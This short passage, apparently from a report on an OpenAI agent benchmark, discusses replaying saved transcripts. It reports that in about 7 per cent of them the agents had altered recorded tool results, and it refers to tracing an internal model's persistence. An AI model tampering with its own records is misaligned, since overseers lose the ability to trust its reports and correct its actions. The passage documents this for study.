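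The existing transcripts are poorly suited to exact replay. Most lack a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7 per cent the agents had altered some of the recorded tool results. OpenAI could instead create new saved states by rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment. It could do this now with GPT-5.6 Sol, but tracing the internal model's persistence would require restoring access to that model.
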